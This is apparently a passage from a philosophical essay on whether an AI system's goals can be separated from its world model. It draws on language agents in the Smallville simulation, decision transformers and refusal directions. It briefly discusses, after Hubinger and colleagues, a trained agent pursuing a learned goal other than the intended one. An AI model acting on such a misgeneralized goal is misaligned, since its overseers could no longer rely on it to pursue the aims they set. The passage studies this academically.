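A system might also have a goal that no single state encodes. Many philosophers define beliefs and desires by what a creature is disposed to do. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this view, the maze agent that is just a large table of actions could want cheese even if no entry in the table represents cheese.

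On this view, "What is its goal?" is a sensible question, but "Which state is its goal?" may not be. Identifying the goal is difficult because many combinations of beliefs and desires can fit the same behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's maze pairs do. Butlin's account narrows the options by taking a system's goal from the reward that shaped it. If an agent learned to go left because the cheese was always there, and still goes left when the cheese is on the right, this account implies that it is failing to achieve its goal. But Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know whether such an agent is instead succeeding at a different goal, which Butlin's account can't tell them. Butlin says his account isn't meant to capture what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

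### Goals that arrive as text

The case that the question is well formed is clearest for models that receive their goals in a prompt. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which combine a language model with files where it stores observations, plans and aims. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program gave the language model this goal along with the agent's important memories, and the agent invited people around town and asked what activities they would like.

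The candidate beliefs in such an agent are sentences in its memory, and the candidate desires are sentences describing what it desires. Someone could change the desired party to a funeral without changing any memory of the neighbours. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these sentences meet the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for beliefs and desires, because they can be true or satisfied, have causal powers, and mostly behave as beliefs and desires do in everyday psychology. These agents also have both under theories based on dispositions to act or on how well an observer can interpret behaviour.

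Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini allow that a theory defining belief by its detailed role in human psychology might exclude language agents, since they work so differently from people. Some philosophers also think that full belief requires conscious experience. But these objections are about whether the agent's states count as beliefs and desires, not whether its files mix up the two.

The files are outside the language model, however, so the separation in them might vanish once the model reads them. One reason to think it doesn't vanish entirely is that, in most language models that write text, the activity at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. So if a prompt gives a train timetable and then an instruction, the model processes the timetable in the same way whether the instruction is to find the fastest train or the cheapest. Whatever it stores about the timetable has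 to be usable for either purpose. If the instruction comes first, the model could instead store each train as already worth taking or not.

This is a counterexample to step 2 as a general claim. But a model that has to serve many goals, and learns them only at the last moment, does have to keep some facts in a form that isn't tied to one goal. Richens and colleagues prove that a world model can be recovered from any sufficiently capable agent that takes goals as inputs, which supports a similar conclusion about what the agent's behaviour must reflect. Neither argument applies to aims that training has built in, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests whatever the prompt.

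### Goals in the same format as beliefs

The essay *On Goal-Models* suggests that an agent's goals are the same type of thing as its world model, except that they represent how the agent wants the world to be. Its author calls the idea inchoate and admits to not knowing what a world model is. Economists usually represent goals with a utility function, which scores every possible state of the world. The essay contrasts this with someone building a cathedral, who has a detailed ideal of how the parts fit together but couldn't say how much worse every other building would be. The builder keeps moving towards the ideal, much as a rocket corrects its course towards a target.

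Goals and world models can be the same type of thing and still be distinct, just as a shopping list and an inventory can have the same format, and even the same words, but be separate pieces of paper. When a reader asked whether the essay meant that goal-models predict actions and world models predict observations, someone who was apparently the essay's author replied that both predict both, and that the difference is mainly one of emphasis. This comes close to saying that "goal or world model?" is an ill-posed question. But the essay also says that its approach lets us talk about the distance between a belief and a goal, which requires one model of each.

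Another commenter gives an example in which a forecast serves as a goal. A decision transformer is a network that learns to predict what players do in recorded games. To make it play, someone asks it to predict the next action, assuming the player eventually wins. Suppose that 90 of 100 recorded players took the left door and 45 of them won, while 10 took the right door and 9 of them won. Of the 54 winners, 83% went left, so the network will usually go left. If the doors themselves caused the difference in win rates, going right would have been much better, since 90% of players who went right won, compared with 50% of those who went left.

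The same output is a good forecast of what a winner did but a poor instruction for winning. Whether it counts as a mistake depends on what it is for, so the two standards remain different even when one state serves as both forecast and instruction. The assumption that the player wins is also a separate input, and someone could replace it with the assumption that the player loses.

### Three verdicts

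One view is that the question is ill-posed because a system's goals and its world model aren't separate. *On Goal-Models* and the active inference researchers who equate desire with prediction come closest to this view, but *On Goal-Models* still has both a goal-model and a world-model. Rajcic and Søgaard also deny that a system's goals are an objective property of it, but their argument is about measuring goals in general and doesn't depend on whether the same states both describe and direct.

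A second view is that the question is well-formed but unanswered. Hubinger and colleagues wrote as if this were true of the networks they had in mind. They defined an internal objective as something explicitly represented in the system, and a network either has such a representation or lacks it. Arghal and colleagues' attempt to decode a language model's map and plans also fits this view.

The remaining view is that the question is well-formed only for some states. This follows from Millikan's theory, which allows for beliefs and desires as well as signals that describe and direct at once. Zhao and colleagues' results on harmfulness and refusal also point to this view. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini support the part about goals written in an agent's files.

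This verdict seems the most plausible, because there are fairly clear cases on both sides. Replacing the party in a Smallville agent's files changes its aim but not its memories, whereas no reported edit to a Sokoban network changes where a box is going without also changing the plan for it. Someone who thinks the question is ill-posed could reply that the aims that matter most for safety are built in by training and may all be like the Sokoban routes. The harmfulness and refusal directions are some evidence against this, but they come from three fairly small models and concern only one kind of aim.
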